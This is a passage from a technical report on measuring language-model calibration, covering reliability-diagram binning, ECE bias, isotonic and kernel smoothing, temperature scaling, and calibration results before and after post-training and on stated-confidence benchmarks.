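Equal-width bins are easy to read and to compare between models, but their points differ greatly in reliability. The first point in the example rests on 50 answers and the last on 650. Equal-count bins even this out. They also show more detail where most of the scores are, which for a confident language model is usually near 1. But they show less detail at the low end, where scores are sparse and a single bin might run from 0.25 to past 0.6.

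Equal-count bins are awkward when many answers share a score, as they often do with stated confidence. If 400 answers have a confidence of exactly 0.9, bins of 200 have to split them up, and the order of the answers in the file may decide which bin each one goes in. Tied answers should stay in the same bin, even if that makes the bins unequal in size.

Neither scheme determines how many bins to use, and on small samples the choice can greatly change the diagram. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, by Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, gives an example with 86 rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger. Their diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins look drastically different, and the one with 10 has a sharp spike near 0.25 that the paper attributes to a bin with few forecasts. A researcher who tries several numbers of bins and publishes the neatest diagram can easily mislead readers without intending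 to. It is safer to fix the number in advance and then check that the main pattern also appears with a different number.

### Splitting and merging bins

The top bin in the example holds 65 percent of the answers, so it is worth splitting. Suppose it consists of 150 answers with mean confidence 0.86 and accuracy 0.60, and 500 with mean confidence 0.977 and accuracy 0.86. Together, the two parts contribute 0.15 × 0.26 + 0.50 × 0.117 = 0.0975 to the ECE, the same as the single bin did, so the total stays at 0.1315.

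The diagram changes a lot, however. With four points, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows steadily as confidence rises. With five, accuracy barely rises between the points at 0.71 and 0.86 confidence (from 0.58 to 0.60), and the gap is widest at 0.86, where it reaches 0.26. Someone who planned to trust answers above 0.8 would see from the five-point diagram that the cut-off should be higher.

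The ECE didn't change because both parts are overconfident. If two bins contain shares $w_1$ and $w_2$ of the answers and have signed gaps $g_1$ and $g_2$, merging them replaces

$$w_1|g_1| + w_2|g_2| \quad \text{with} \quad |w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2|$$

Merging two bins leaves the ECE unchanged when their gaps have the same sign. When the signs differ, the gaps partly cancel and the ECE falls. This could be happening in the bin from 0.6 to 0.8. Its 200 answers might be 100 with confidence 0.65 and accuracy 0.70, and 100 with confidence 0.77 and accuracy 0.46. The first group is underconfident by 0.05 and the second overconfident by 0.31. Together they average 0.71 confidence and 0.58 accuracy, as in the table, but putting them in separate bins would raise the ECE from 0.1315 to 0.1415.

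Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the bins stay fixed while the number of answers grows without limit, the binned ECE converges to a value at or below the true calibration error, and strictly below it whenever a bin mixes overconfident and underconfident scores. They warn that using a few wide bins with a lot of data can therefore make a model look better calibrated than it is. This effect can only be small near the top of the scale, because answers with a confidence of 0.977 can be underconfident by at most 0.023.

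A measure based on squared gaps is more sensitive to binning. The weighted average of the squared gaps in the example is 0.0185 with four bins and 0.0209 with five. Merging two bins lowers this average whenever their gaps differ, even if both gaps have the same sign.

### Intervals and consistency bars

The standard errors in the table come from the formula

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

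where $a$ is the accuracy in the bin and $n$ is its number of answers. The standard error is the typical amount by which the accuracy would vary between samples of that size. The gap in the first bin is only 0.3 standard errors and the gap in the second is 1.4, so either could easily be chance. The gap in the third bin is 3.7 standard errors and the gap in the last is more than 9, and chance is a very unlikely explanation for either of them.

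If all the answers in a bin are right, which can happen at the top of the scale, this formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the accuracy were known exactly. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, gives a 95 percent range of 0.93 to 1 for 50 right answers out of 50.

An interval around the accuracy shows which true accuracies are plausible. Consistency bars, introduced by Bröcker and Smith (2007), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, instead show where the points would probably fall if the model were perfectly calibrated. They work with any method of binning. Vaicenavicius and colleagues construct them by resampling:

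1. Draw as many scores as there are answers from the model's own scores, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Give each drawn score an artificial mark, right with a probability equal to the score. A score of 0.9 gets "right" nine times in ten.
3. Bin these scores and marks and record the gap in each bin.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times.
5. In each bin, draw a bar from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the recorded gaps, centred near the diagonal.

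The artificial data come from a model that is calibrated by construction, so any gaps in them are noise. For simple bins, the binomial distribution gives nearly the same bars without resampling. The approximate 90 percent ranges for the example are:

| Mean confidence | Accuracy | Interval around the accuracy | Consistency bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.19 to 0.41 | 0.21 to 0.43 |
| 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.36 to 0.52 | 0.43 to 0.59 |
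| 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.52 to 0.64 | 0.66 to 0.76 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.77 to 0.83 | 0.94 to 0.96 |

The first two accuracies fall inside their consistency bars and the last two fall well outside. The bar in the top bin is the narrowest because a calibrated model with 95 percent confidence would make few mistakes, and the number of mistakes would vary little.

A point slightly outside its bar is weak evidence of miscalibration. With 90 percent bars, a perfectly calibrated model has about a one-in-three chance of at least one point falling outside its bar among four bins, and about a two-in-three chance among ten. Both kinds of interval assume that the answers are independent. If the data include repeated samples of the same questions, the resampling should draw whole questions, keeping all the answers to each one together, or the bars will be too short.

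### Why ECE comes out too high

Noise also inflates the ECE, because chance gaps above and below the diagonal add up instead of cancelling. For a perfectly calibrated bin with mean confidence $c$, the expected absolute gap is roughly

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\text{gap}| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n}} \approx 0.8\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n}}$$

For a perfectly calibrated model, the average gap that chance produces between confidence and accuracy in a bin of 50 answers with confidence near 0.7 is 0.8 × 0.065, or about 0.05. If the model gave 1,000 such answers, sorted into 20 bins of 50, its ECE would therefore be about 0.05. Five bins of 200 would halve that to about 0.026. With smaller bins, fewer real errors cancel out, but noise adds more to the ECE.

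The bias matters most for models that are nearly calibrated. A large gap keeps its sign in almost every sample, so taking its absolute value adds little bias. A perfectly calibrated model with the scores in the example would have an expected ECE of about 0.016, far below the observed 0.1315. But an ECE of 0.02 on a test of this size would be almost no evidence of miscalibration.

The amount of bias also differs between models. With 50 answers in a bin, a calibrated model's expected gap is about 0.056 at a confidence of 0.5 and 0.012 at 0.99, so a calibrated model with more extreme scores tends to get a lower ECE. Vaicenavicius and colleagues compared reliability diagrams for three image classifiers and found no grounds to reject calibration for LeNet, an old and simple network. The diagrams for the newer ResNet and DenseNet were less consistent with calibration, but these networks could still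 get lower ECEs than LeNet, depending on the binning.

One recommended check is to compare the observed ECE with the ECEs of the artificial datasets used for the consistency bars. The share of artificial ECEs at least as large as the observed one is a p-value for the hypothesis of perfect calibration. This test separates miscalibration from noise, but it doesn't measure how large the miscalibration is. As Lane notes, with a big enough dataset the test will reject perfect calibration for any real model.

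Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, measured the bias on data where the true calibration error was known. They took the scores of 176 real two-class classifiers, fitted a model of how accuracy depended on each classifier's scores, and generated new outcomes from that model. Most methods that fit the curve and measure its distance from the diagonal on the same answers, as binned ECE does, overestimated the error in 69 to 98 percent of trials.

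Their own estimator, V-ECE, uses separate answers for the two tasks. It fits a correction curve on four fifths of the answers and uses the curve to guess, for each remaining answer, whether accuracy at that score is below or above the score. It rotates through the fifths and then computes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(c_i - y_i)$$

where $s_i$ is +1 if the curve indicates overconfidence at $c_i$ and −1 if it indicates underconfidence. A wrong guess lowers the result, so on average the estimate can't exceed the true error. If the curve indicated overconfidence at every score in the 1,000-answer example, the result would be the signed gap, 0.1315. Versions of this estimator were too high in only 13 to 34 percent of trials.

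Plain binning did better in this benchmark than its bias might suggest. ECE with 15 equal-count bins was statistically tied with the default V-ECE in accuracy, while ECE with 15 equal-width bins was significantly worse. Methods that reuse the same answers also ranked the models on a dataset better than V-ECE did, perhaps because much of their bias is shared. The classifiers used tabular data and were mostly well calibrated (the median true error was 0.012), so the results may not carry over to badly overconfident language models. Still, they are a good reason to prefer equal-count bins when calculating an ECE.

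### Isotonic curves

Binning is a simple form of regression, because it estimates accuracy at each confidence level by averaging nearby marks. Other forms of regression can draw the curve without a choice of bins. Dimitriadis and his co-authors use isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never goes down as confidence rises. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm does this as follows:

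1. Sort the answers by confidence and treat each as its own block, with a value of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
2. Wherever a block has a higher value than the next one, merge the two and give the merged block the accuracy of all its answers.
3. Repeat until no block has a higher value than the next.

Suppose eight answers, ordered from lowest to highest confidence, have the marks 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The second answer is right and the third is wrong, so they merge into a block with value 1/2. The fourth answer's 0 is lower than 1/2, so it joins the block, which now has value 1/3. The fifth and sixth merge into a block with value 1/2. The final values are 0, then 1/3 three times, 1/2 twice, and 1 twice.

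Each flat stretch of the resulting curve is a bin whose edges come from the data, so two researchers with the same scores and marks will draw the same curve. For the Niamey forecasts, the method replaced the conflicting diagrams with a single one, without the spike. It also gives a measure of miscalibration, the amount by which the Brier score improves when the curve's values replace the original scores. The curve has no preset bins, so the histogram needs its own, and the method's software chooses their width by a standard formula.

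The method can add consistency bands around the diagonal or confidence bands around the curve. In simulations, 90 percent bands contained the curve about 90 percent of the time or slightly more. Like the bars for binned diagrams, the bands rely on the answers being independent or at least interchangeable.

The main drawback of isotonic regression is its assumption that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. Dimitriadis and his co-authors consider this assumption natural, because practitioners usually dismiss a dip as an artefact. But a language model could have a real dip if, for example, it were most confident about popular misconceptions and so less accurate at a confidence of 0.95 than at 0.85. Suppose that in the 1,000-answer example, the 150 answers with mean confidence 0.86 had an accuracy of 0.56, below the 0.58 of the 200 answers before them. Isotonic regression applied to these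 groups would merge them into one flat stretch at 0.57, and it would flatten a real dip of any size in the same way. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) points out that flat stretches are themselves a sign of miscalibration, so the diagram would still show a fault, but a reader couldn't tell whether accuracy had levelled off or fallen. Silva Filho and colleagues also describe isotonic regression as suboptimal when the true curve goes down anywhere.

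The ends of the curve should also be read cautiously. In the example with eight answers, the curve starts at 0 and ends at 1 only because the first answer happened to be wrong and the last two right. Even with many answers in total, the outermost blocks may contain only a few.

### Kernel smoothing

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, estimate the accuracy at each confidence level $t$ as a weighted average of all the marks:

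$$\hat{a}(t) = \frac{\sum_i K_\sigma(t, c_i)\, y_i}{\sum_i K_\sigma(t, c_i)}$$

The weight $K_\sigma(t, c_i)$, called a kernel, follows a bell curve of width $\sigma$, the bandwidth, so answers with scores close to $t$ count most. Near 0 and 1, where the bell would extend past the end of the scale, the method reflects the excess back inside. The reliability curve has no steps and can go down as well as up.

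The bandwidth $\sigma$ plays the same role as the bin width, but the method chooses it automatically. Each $\sigma$ gives a version of ECE, calculated from the smoothed gaps. This ECE never rises as $\sigma$ grows, because wider smoothing lets more gaps of opposite sign cancel. The method picks the $\sigma$ at which the ECE equals $\sigma$, and that shared value is the SmoothECE.

SmoothECE is more stable than binned ECE. Suppose a model gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.5 each and 50 are right, so the binned ECE is zero. If the confidence of each right answer rises by 0.001 and that of each wrong answer falls by 0.001, a bin edge at 0.5 would separate the two groups and the binned ECE would jump to 0.499. SmoothECE would barely change. Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that it is always at least half the distance to calibration and at most twice the square root of that distance. The distance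 to calibration is the smallest average change in confidence that would make the model perfectly calibrated.

But the automatic bandwidth can blur the curve of a badly calibrated model. In the 1,000-answer example, all the gaps have the same sign, so the SmoothECE, and therefore the bandwidth, is 0.1315. The two groups in the top bin, at confidences of 0.86 and 0.977, are less than one bandwidth apart. If every score equals its group's mean, the smoothed curve shows accuracies of 0.77 and 0.81 for these groups, while their true accuracies are 0.60 and 0.86. The largest gap in the data, at 0.86 confidence, therefore shrinks from 0.26 to 0.09.

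Smoothing works better for nearly calibrated models than for poorly calibrated ones, because a small SmoothECE means a small bandwidth. The PyPI listing for Błasiok and Nakkiran's plotting package labels its binned diagram "not recommended for usage", which seems too strong for models as overconfident as the one in the example. They do consider plain bins reasonable when a model uses only a few distinct scores, as with rain forecasts issued in steps of 10 percent.

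Their software uses the thickness of the curve to show the number of predictions. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) tested this style on several methods for correcting a classifier's scores. The plots revealed problems with one method, but two others were much harder to compare than in plots that also showed how sharp the predictions were. The paper recommends laying a separate density plot over the diagram. In their later study of language models, Nakkiran and colleagues drew smoothed curves with an ordinary histogram, which is also easier to read than line thickness.

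### Choosing a method

The choice of bins should depend first on the form of the scores. If confidence is stated in round numbers, each value needs its own bin. The same is true of a meaning probability estimated from ten samples, which can only be a multiple of 0.1. Values with very few answers can be merged with their neighbours.

For scores that vary continuously, such as option probabilities and probe outputs, an isotonic curve with consistency bands is a good default if accuracy probably rises with confidence. It requires no choice of bins and works on samples of a few hundred. If accuracy might dip as confidence rises, plain bins with consistency bars are safer because, unlike an isotonic curve, they can show the dip. Kernel smoothing can also show a dip, and is convenient for comparing many nearly calibrated models because the curve and its summary number come from the same calculation.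 A binned diagram next to the smooth one helps readers notice excessive blurring.

With fewer than about 100 answers, no method can recover the shape of the curve. Even a single bin of 100 answers with an accuracy of 0.7 has a 95 percent interval of about 9 points on either side. Dividing the answers by class makes the problem worse. With so few answers, the overall signed gap with its interval is more informative than a curve.

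### What to report with a published diagram

Readers need enough detail to redraw the diagram and to judge which gaps are real:

- the exact definition of the confidence score, and whether the researcher adjusted it, for example by temperature scaling
- the number of questions and answers, in total and in each bin, and how many answers had no usable score
- the rule for the bins and their edges, or the smoothing method and its bandwidth
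- whether the points are at mean confidence or at bin centres
- the type and level of the intervals, and whether the resampling kept repeated answers to one question together
- overall mean confidence and accuracy, and the ECE with the value expected from a calibrated model with the same scores

A caption for the example could read: "Option probabilities are renormalised over four letters, without temperature scaling. The model answered each of 1,000 questions once, and none were excluded. The five bins have equal width from 0 to 1; the lowest is empty and the others hold 50, 100, 200 and 650 answers. Points are at each bin's mean confidence, and bars show 90 percent binomial consistency intervals. Mean confidence is 0.827, accuracy is 0.695 and ECE is 0.132 (about 0.016 is expected under perfect calibration)." Publishing each answer's score and mark as well would let readers try other bins.

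## Diagnosing overconfidence and underconfidence from the curve

A model is overconfident where its curve lies below the diagonal and underconfident where it lies above. How the gap changes with confidence can suggest its cause and whether a simple correction will work. The table shows five curve shapes, with the accuracy a model might have at confidences of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 for each.

| Shape | At 0.3 | At 0.6 | At 0.9 | What it implies |
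|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the diagonal | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.72 | Overconfident, most of all when confidence is high |
| Above the diagonal | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.97 | Underconfident at every level |
| Crossing the diagonal | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.75 | Scores too extreme: too low at the bottom, too high at the top |
| Shifted throughout | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | Overconfident by the same amount at every level |
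| Flat | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Confidence unrelated to accuracy |

A curve can also cross the diagonal the other way, with accuracy below confidence on the left and above it on the right. In that case the scores are not extreme enough.

The same fault can look different depending on which probabilities the diagram includes. If a model chooses between two options, its chosen answer always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a diagram of chosen answers has no left half. Scores that are too extreme produce a curve entirely below the diagonal. If the diagram also included the rejected options, the curve for the same scores would cross the diagonal.

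A shifted curve suggests an offset rather than exaggerated scores. For example, the model may give one class too much probability on every question, which per-class curves can reveal. A flat curve means the scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones, sometimes because nearly all the scores fall in a narrow range.

### When opposite errors cancel

The signed gap can be zero even when a model is overconfident on some answers and underconfident on others. Suppose a model gives 500 answers a confidence of 0.9 and gets 80 percent of them right, and gives another 500 a confidence of 0.5 and gets 60 percent right. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so the signed gap is zero, but the model is overconfident by 0.10 on the first group and underconfident by 0.10 on the second.

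Splitting the ECE into two parts makes both faults visible:

$$E_{\text{over}} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\max\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m),\,0\bigr), \qquad E_{\text{under}} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\max\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m),\,0\bigr)$$

The first sum includes only the overconfident bins and the second only the underconfident ones. Their total is the ECE and their difference is the signed gap, so anyone who has those two numbers can recover the parts:

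$$E_{\text{over}} = \frac{\text{ECE} + \text{gap}}{2}, \qquad E_{\text{under}} = \frac{\text{ECE} - \text{gap}}{2}$$

In the example above, the ECE is 0.10, and the overconfident and underconfident parts are 0.05 each. The first example in this report, with 20 answers, had an ECE of 0.15 and a signed gap of +0.10, so its overconfident part is 0.125 and its underconfident part is 0.025.

Noise inflates both parts, just as it inflates the ECE. A perfectly calibrated model with the scores of the earlier 1,000-answer example would have an ECE of about 0.016 by chance, or roughly 0.008 on each side. An underconfident part of 0.01 in a test of that size would therefore be very weak evidence of underconfidence.

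Berta and colleagues prove that the true calibration error splits in the same way, and they estimate the two parts without bins. With $s_i$ as in their estimate of the total error (+1 for overconfidence and −1 for underconfidence), the two estimates are

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,s_i=+1}(c_i - y_i) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,s_i=-1}(y_i - c_i)$$

On average, neither estimate exceeds the true value of its part. The paper illustrates the method on artificial two-class data with most scores near 0 and 1. When the model was overconfident everywhere, the method found no underconfidence. When the model had both overconfidence and underconfidence, the two parts were equal and added up to the total. These results show that the method works when the answer is known, but they aren't evidence about language models.

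The paper's two-class definition measures confidence in whichever class has a probability above 0.5, so it reverses the diagnosis when the chosen answer's probability is below 0.5. Suppose a model chooses B with a probability of 0.40, and such answers are right 30 percent of the time. By the definition used here, the model is overconfident by 0.10. The two-class definition would instead treat 0.40 as a 60 percent prediction that the answer is wrong. Such answers are wrong 70 percent of the time, so the model would count as underconfident. Four-option questions often produce scores below 0.5, so researchers should use the sign of confidence minus accuracy throughout to distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

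### Temperature scaling as a test

Temperature scaling is mainly a correction method, but it also works as a test of what went wrong:

1. Divide the marked questions at random into a fitting set and a test set.
2. On the fitting set, find the temperature $T$ that minimises the negative log-likelihood.
3. Divide the logits of the test questions by $T$, recompute the confidence scores and redraw the diagram.

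The negative log-likelihood is

$$\text{NLL}(T) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{i,k_i}(T)$$

where $k_i$ is the correct option for question $i$ and $p_{i,k_i}(T)$ is the probability the model gives it at temperature $T$. It penalises a model heavily for giving the correct option a very low probability. A fitted $T$ above 1 means that the original probabilities were too extreme, and a $T$ below 1 means that they were not extreme enough.

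If the new curve follows the diagonal on the test set, the model's scores contained the right information and only needed rescaling. If a clear pattern of gaps remains, something other than their scale is wrong. Redrawing the curve is necessary because the fit minimises the NLL rather than the ECE and will return a temperature even when no temperature fits well.

A quick version of the test on the 1,000-answer example uses only the confidence scores. It converts each score $c$ to log-odds, $\log\frac{c}{1-c}$, halves the log-odds and converts back. This is equivalent to applying $T = 2$ when the only options are "right" and "wrong". The full version applies $T = 2$ to the logits of all four letters. Its result depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the other three letters, so the last column gives a range.

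| Mean confidence | Accuracy | Halved log-odds | Four-option softmax at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.28 to 0.30 |
| 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.37 to 0.51 |
| 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.72 to 0.81 |

Halving the log-odds moves the high scores close to the measured accuracies, taking 0.95 to 0.81 and 0.71 to 0.61. But it moves 0.32 to 0.41, away from the measured 0.30, because it pulls every score towards 0.5. A four-option softmax pulls the probabilities towards 0.25 instead, and its ranges include the measured accuracy in all four rows. So a single temperature might correct this model, even though halving the log-odds suggests otherwise. A researcher who has the logits should use all of them.

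The ranges also show that temperature scaling can change how answers to different questions rank by probability. An answer with a probability of 0.71 falls to 0.47 if the other three letters share the rest equally, while one with 0.51 stays at 0.51 if one other letter has all the rest. The AUROC may therefore change a little.

Temperature scaling can't correct a shifted curve. The shifted model in the first table has accuracies of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80 at confidences of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Halving its log-odds gives confidences of 0.40, 0.55 and 0.75, which increases the error at the lowest confidence. Subtracting 0.5 from the log-odds gives 0.21, 0.48 and 0.85, which are much closer to the accuracies. Guo and colleagues describe an older method, Platt scaling, that fits both a multiplier and an added constant. If Platt scaling brings the curve back to the diagonal and temperature scaling does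 not, the model's scores have an offset.

Neither method can fix a flat curve. For the flat model in the table, dividing the log-odds by 5.4 lowers 0.9 to the correct 0.60, but it also moves 0.6 to 0.52 and 0.3 to 0.46. The ECE may fall because the scores are closer together, but the scores still can't be used to tell which answers are right.

### The 2017 results on image and text classifiers

The best-known evidence that miscalibration can be a matter of scale comes from Guo and colleagues, who tested 19 combinations of classifier and dataset, covering six image datasets and four text datasets. ECE, measured with 15 bins, was typically between 4 and 10 percent. Dividing the logits by a single temperature reduced it in 18 of the 19 cases.

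The clearest case was ResNet, a 110-layer network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories. Its average confidence was well above its accuracy, and its ECE was 16.53 percent. Temperature scaling reduced this to 1.26 percent and brought the curve close to the diagonal. On the same images, it reduced the ECE of the older five-layer LeNet from 4.85 to 2.02 percent. The correction was less complete for a classifier of news articles, whose ECE fell from 8.02 to 4.11 percent. ECE rose only for a classifier of Reuters articles that was already well calibrated, from 0.85 to 0.91 percent.

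More flexible corrections did no better than temperature scaling on the images. Vector scaling fits a separate multiplier and constant for each class, but the fitted values were nearly the same for all classes, so it amounted to temperature scaling. Matrix scaling fits a weight for every pair of classes and overfitted badly, raising the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.49 percent. These results are good evidence that a single number could correct most of these networks' miscalibration.

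Guo and colleagues also suggest how the overconfidence arose. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce its training loss further only by becoming more confident. In the later stages of one training run on CIFAR-100, the error rate on test images fell from 29 to 27 percent, but the NLL got worse because the network's probability estimates were becoming less accurate. Deeper and wider networks had higher ECEs, though Guo and colleagues say they can't claim that size was the cause.

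A single temperature may explain less in other settings. In a benchmark by Berta and colleagues, temperature scaling as the fitted curve recovered a median of 71 percent of the known calibration error, compared with 84 percent for a more flexible curve, though most of the classifiers had little calibration error.

### Language models before and after post-training

Post-training is any training done after the base model has learned to predict text, including instruction-tuning and preference training. Comparing the curves from before and after post-training shows how it affects confidence.

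OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains an early and widely known pair of such curves, based on GPT-4's answers to part of MMLU, a set of four-option questions on 57 subjects. The ECE was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after. According to the report, the two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. Those questions were different from the ones used for the curves, but the result suggests that post-training changed the model's probabilities much more than its ability to choose the right option.

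These two ECEs are not comparable with most others because the diagrams include the probability of every option, not just the chosen one. The four probabilities for a question add up to one, and exactly one option is right, so the mean probability and the share of correct options are both 0.25. The signed gap between them is therefore zero even when the model is badly calibrated, and exaggerated probabilities appear as a curve that crosses the diagonal.

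Including every option also makes the ECE smaller. Suppose a model gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.97 and each of the other three options 0.01, and is right 85 percent of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other options. The gap between probability and accuracy is 0.12 for the chosen answers and 0.04 for each of the others, so the ECE over all options is 0.06, half the ECE for the chosen answers alone. If GPT-4's errors had this pattern, an ECE of 0.074 over all options would correspond to about 0.15 on chosen answers, which is substantial miscalibration.

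*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) plotted only the answers each model chose on medical exam questions. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93 percent of the time. Answers to which its predecessor, GPT-3.5, gave a similar probability were right only 55 percent of the time. The paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale, but two models are not enough to establish this, particularly since developers can change much more than size between versions.

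Later work also found overconfidence after post-training in open models. Nakkiran's comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B, described earlier, suggested that preference training was the cause. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found significant overconfidence in a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with the same preference method, direct preference optimisation. Further fine-tuning improved the model's curve. For models tuned heavily for performance, the paper adds a penalty on ECE to the training loss.

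Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, asked whether instruction-tuning affects confidence in languages missing from the tuning data. They tuned each of three base models on instruction datasets in widely used languages, then tested them on translated multiple-choice questions from GlobalMMLU (42 languages, four options per question) and MMLU-ProX (29 languages, up to ten options). The confidence scores were option probabilities, so this is white-box evidence. The table gives the ECE before and after tuning on two datasets, OpenHermes and Tulu3Mixture.

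| Model and test | Base | OpenHermes | Tulu3Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, GlobalMMLU | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.185 |
| Mistral-7B, GlobalMMLU | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.066 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GlobalMMLU | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.073 |
| Gemma2-2B, MMLU-ProX | 0.040 | 0.171 | 0.100 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU-ProX | 0.150 | 0.132 | 0.129 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-ProX | 0.143 | 0.159 | 0.163 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that tuning worsened calibration in all languages. Their averages support this for GlobalMMLU, but Mistral-7B's ECE on MMLU-ProX fell after tuning on either dataset. The effect also varied greatly in size. Tuning on OpenHermes multiplied Gemma2-2B's ECE on GlobalMMLU by six but barely changed Mistral-7B's.

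The diagrams for Yoruba, a West African language absent from the tuning data, help explain the increases in ECE. After tuning, the points moved to the right but not up or down, so the models had become more confident but their accuracy had not changed. This would not be clear from ECE alone, because a fall in accuracy at the same confidence can also increase it. On the diagram, that fall would move the points down.

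Huang and colleagues then tried label smoothing. Training targets normally give all the probability to the correct token. With a smoothing rate of 0.1, they give that token 90 percent and spread the other 10 percent evenly over all tokens, so training no longer rewards extreme confidence. For Gemma2-2B tuned on OpenHermes, this reduced the ECE on GlobalMMLU from 0.317 to 0.044, while accuracy hardly changed (0.372 to 0.370). Smoothing lowered the ECE in every combination of model, tuning data and test in the study, even though the tuning data contained no examples in languages such as Yoruba.

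### Recent diagrams of stated confidence

Two recent benchmarks cover newer commercial models, but both rely entirely on stated confidence, so their curves are black-box evidence.

The first is KalshiBench, from *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025). Nel asked five models 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. All the events were settled after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the outcomes. Nel reports severe overconfidence, with ECEs from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning.

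Those ECEs are unreliable because some models seem to have misread the prompt. It asked for their confidence that the answer was "yes", from 0 to 100, but also said they should be right about 70 percent of the time when 70 percent confident. A model that answers "no" and is 80 percent sure should write 20 under the first instruction but could easily write 80 because of the second. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times and gave a number below 50 only once. It was almost certainly reporting confidence in its own answer, but the benchmark scored those numbers as the probability of "yes".

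The published reliability diagram has the same problem. Its "accuracy" for GPT-5.2 averages 40 percent, which is the share of questions whose outcome was "yes". The model's real accuracy was 65.3 percent. For answers above 90 percent confidence, the diagram shows 33.7 percent accuracy, a gap of 62 points between confidence and accuracy. Elsewhere the paper reports that GPT-5.2 was wrong 27.7 percent of the time in that range, which implies a gap closer to 24 points.

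Nel's figures for mean confidence avoid most of the confusion, because they count a 20 as 80 percent confidence in "no". Subtracting accuracy from them gives a safer signed gap:

| Model | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 | Published ECE | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 | +4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 | +9.4 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 | +12.3 points |
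| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.395 | +14.8 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.297 | +16.0 points |

All five models still look overconfident, but much less so. With about 300 questions, the standard error is close to 3 points, so the evidence of overconfidence is weak for Claude Opus 4.5 and strong for the other four. Much of the difference in published ECE seems to reflect how each model interpreted the prompt. Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest ECE, was the only model that gave nearly as many numbers below 50 as "no" answers.

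The second benchmark, ConfidenceBench, asked more clearly for the probability that the model's own answer was correct. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran each model on the questions three times and found curves of several different shapes. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a nearly flat curve, with an accuracy of 55 percent and an ECE of 0.344. Its stated confidence was mostly either near 25 percent or above 80 percent, but high confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right. Temperature scaling would not fix this, and it would not change a stated confidence of 100 percent at all, because the log-odds of a probability of 1 are infinite.

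Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, was mildly underconfident on all four types of question (spatial reasoning, precise mathematics, recalling words from books, and facts it had no way of knowing), with an overall ECE of 0.069. Its Brier score was 0.103, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's, but Gemini was more accurate (83 percent against 76), while Claude's curve was closer to the diagonal, with a SmoothECE of 0.059 against 0.115.

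ffrench-Constant and colleagues also report that strong models were underconfident on the unknowable questions. These models usually gave 25 percent, the rate for blind guessing among four options, but were right more often than that. There were only 50 such questions, so a model that guessed blindly would have a standard error of about 6 points, and repeating the same questions three times doesn't add much information. The single human tester got 28 percent of them right.

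Results from the two benchmarks seem to conflict on whether longer reasoning harms calibration. Nel argues that it does, based mainly on GPT-5.2's high ECE, which the prompt problem inflated. The three models that Nel describes as using extended or enhanced reasoning have the largest signed gaps in the table, but they differ from the other two in many ways besides reasoning. ConfidenceBench has a better comparison because it ran GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. The Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high, so it was no worse at the higher levels than at low effort. The ECEs were 0.078, 0.067 and 0.076, which differ too little, given the variation between runs, to show an effect on calibration in either direction.

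## Reading the histogram and detecting a collapsed confidence range

A collapsed confidence range may not show on the reliability diagram, so researchers should check the histogram separately, in four steps:

1. Separate the right answers from the wrong ones and draw a histogram of each, using the same bars.
2. Scale each histogram to percentages of its own group, so that the larger group doesn't hide the shape of the smaller one.
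3. If most scores are above about 0.95, redraw both histograms on a log-odds axis.
4. Report the standard deviation of the scores, the share of answers at the commonest value, and the AUROC.

### Separate histograms for right and wrong answers

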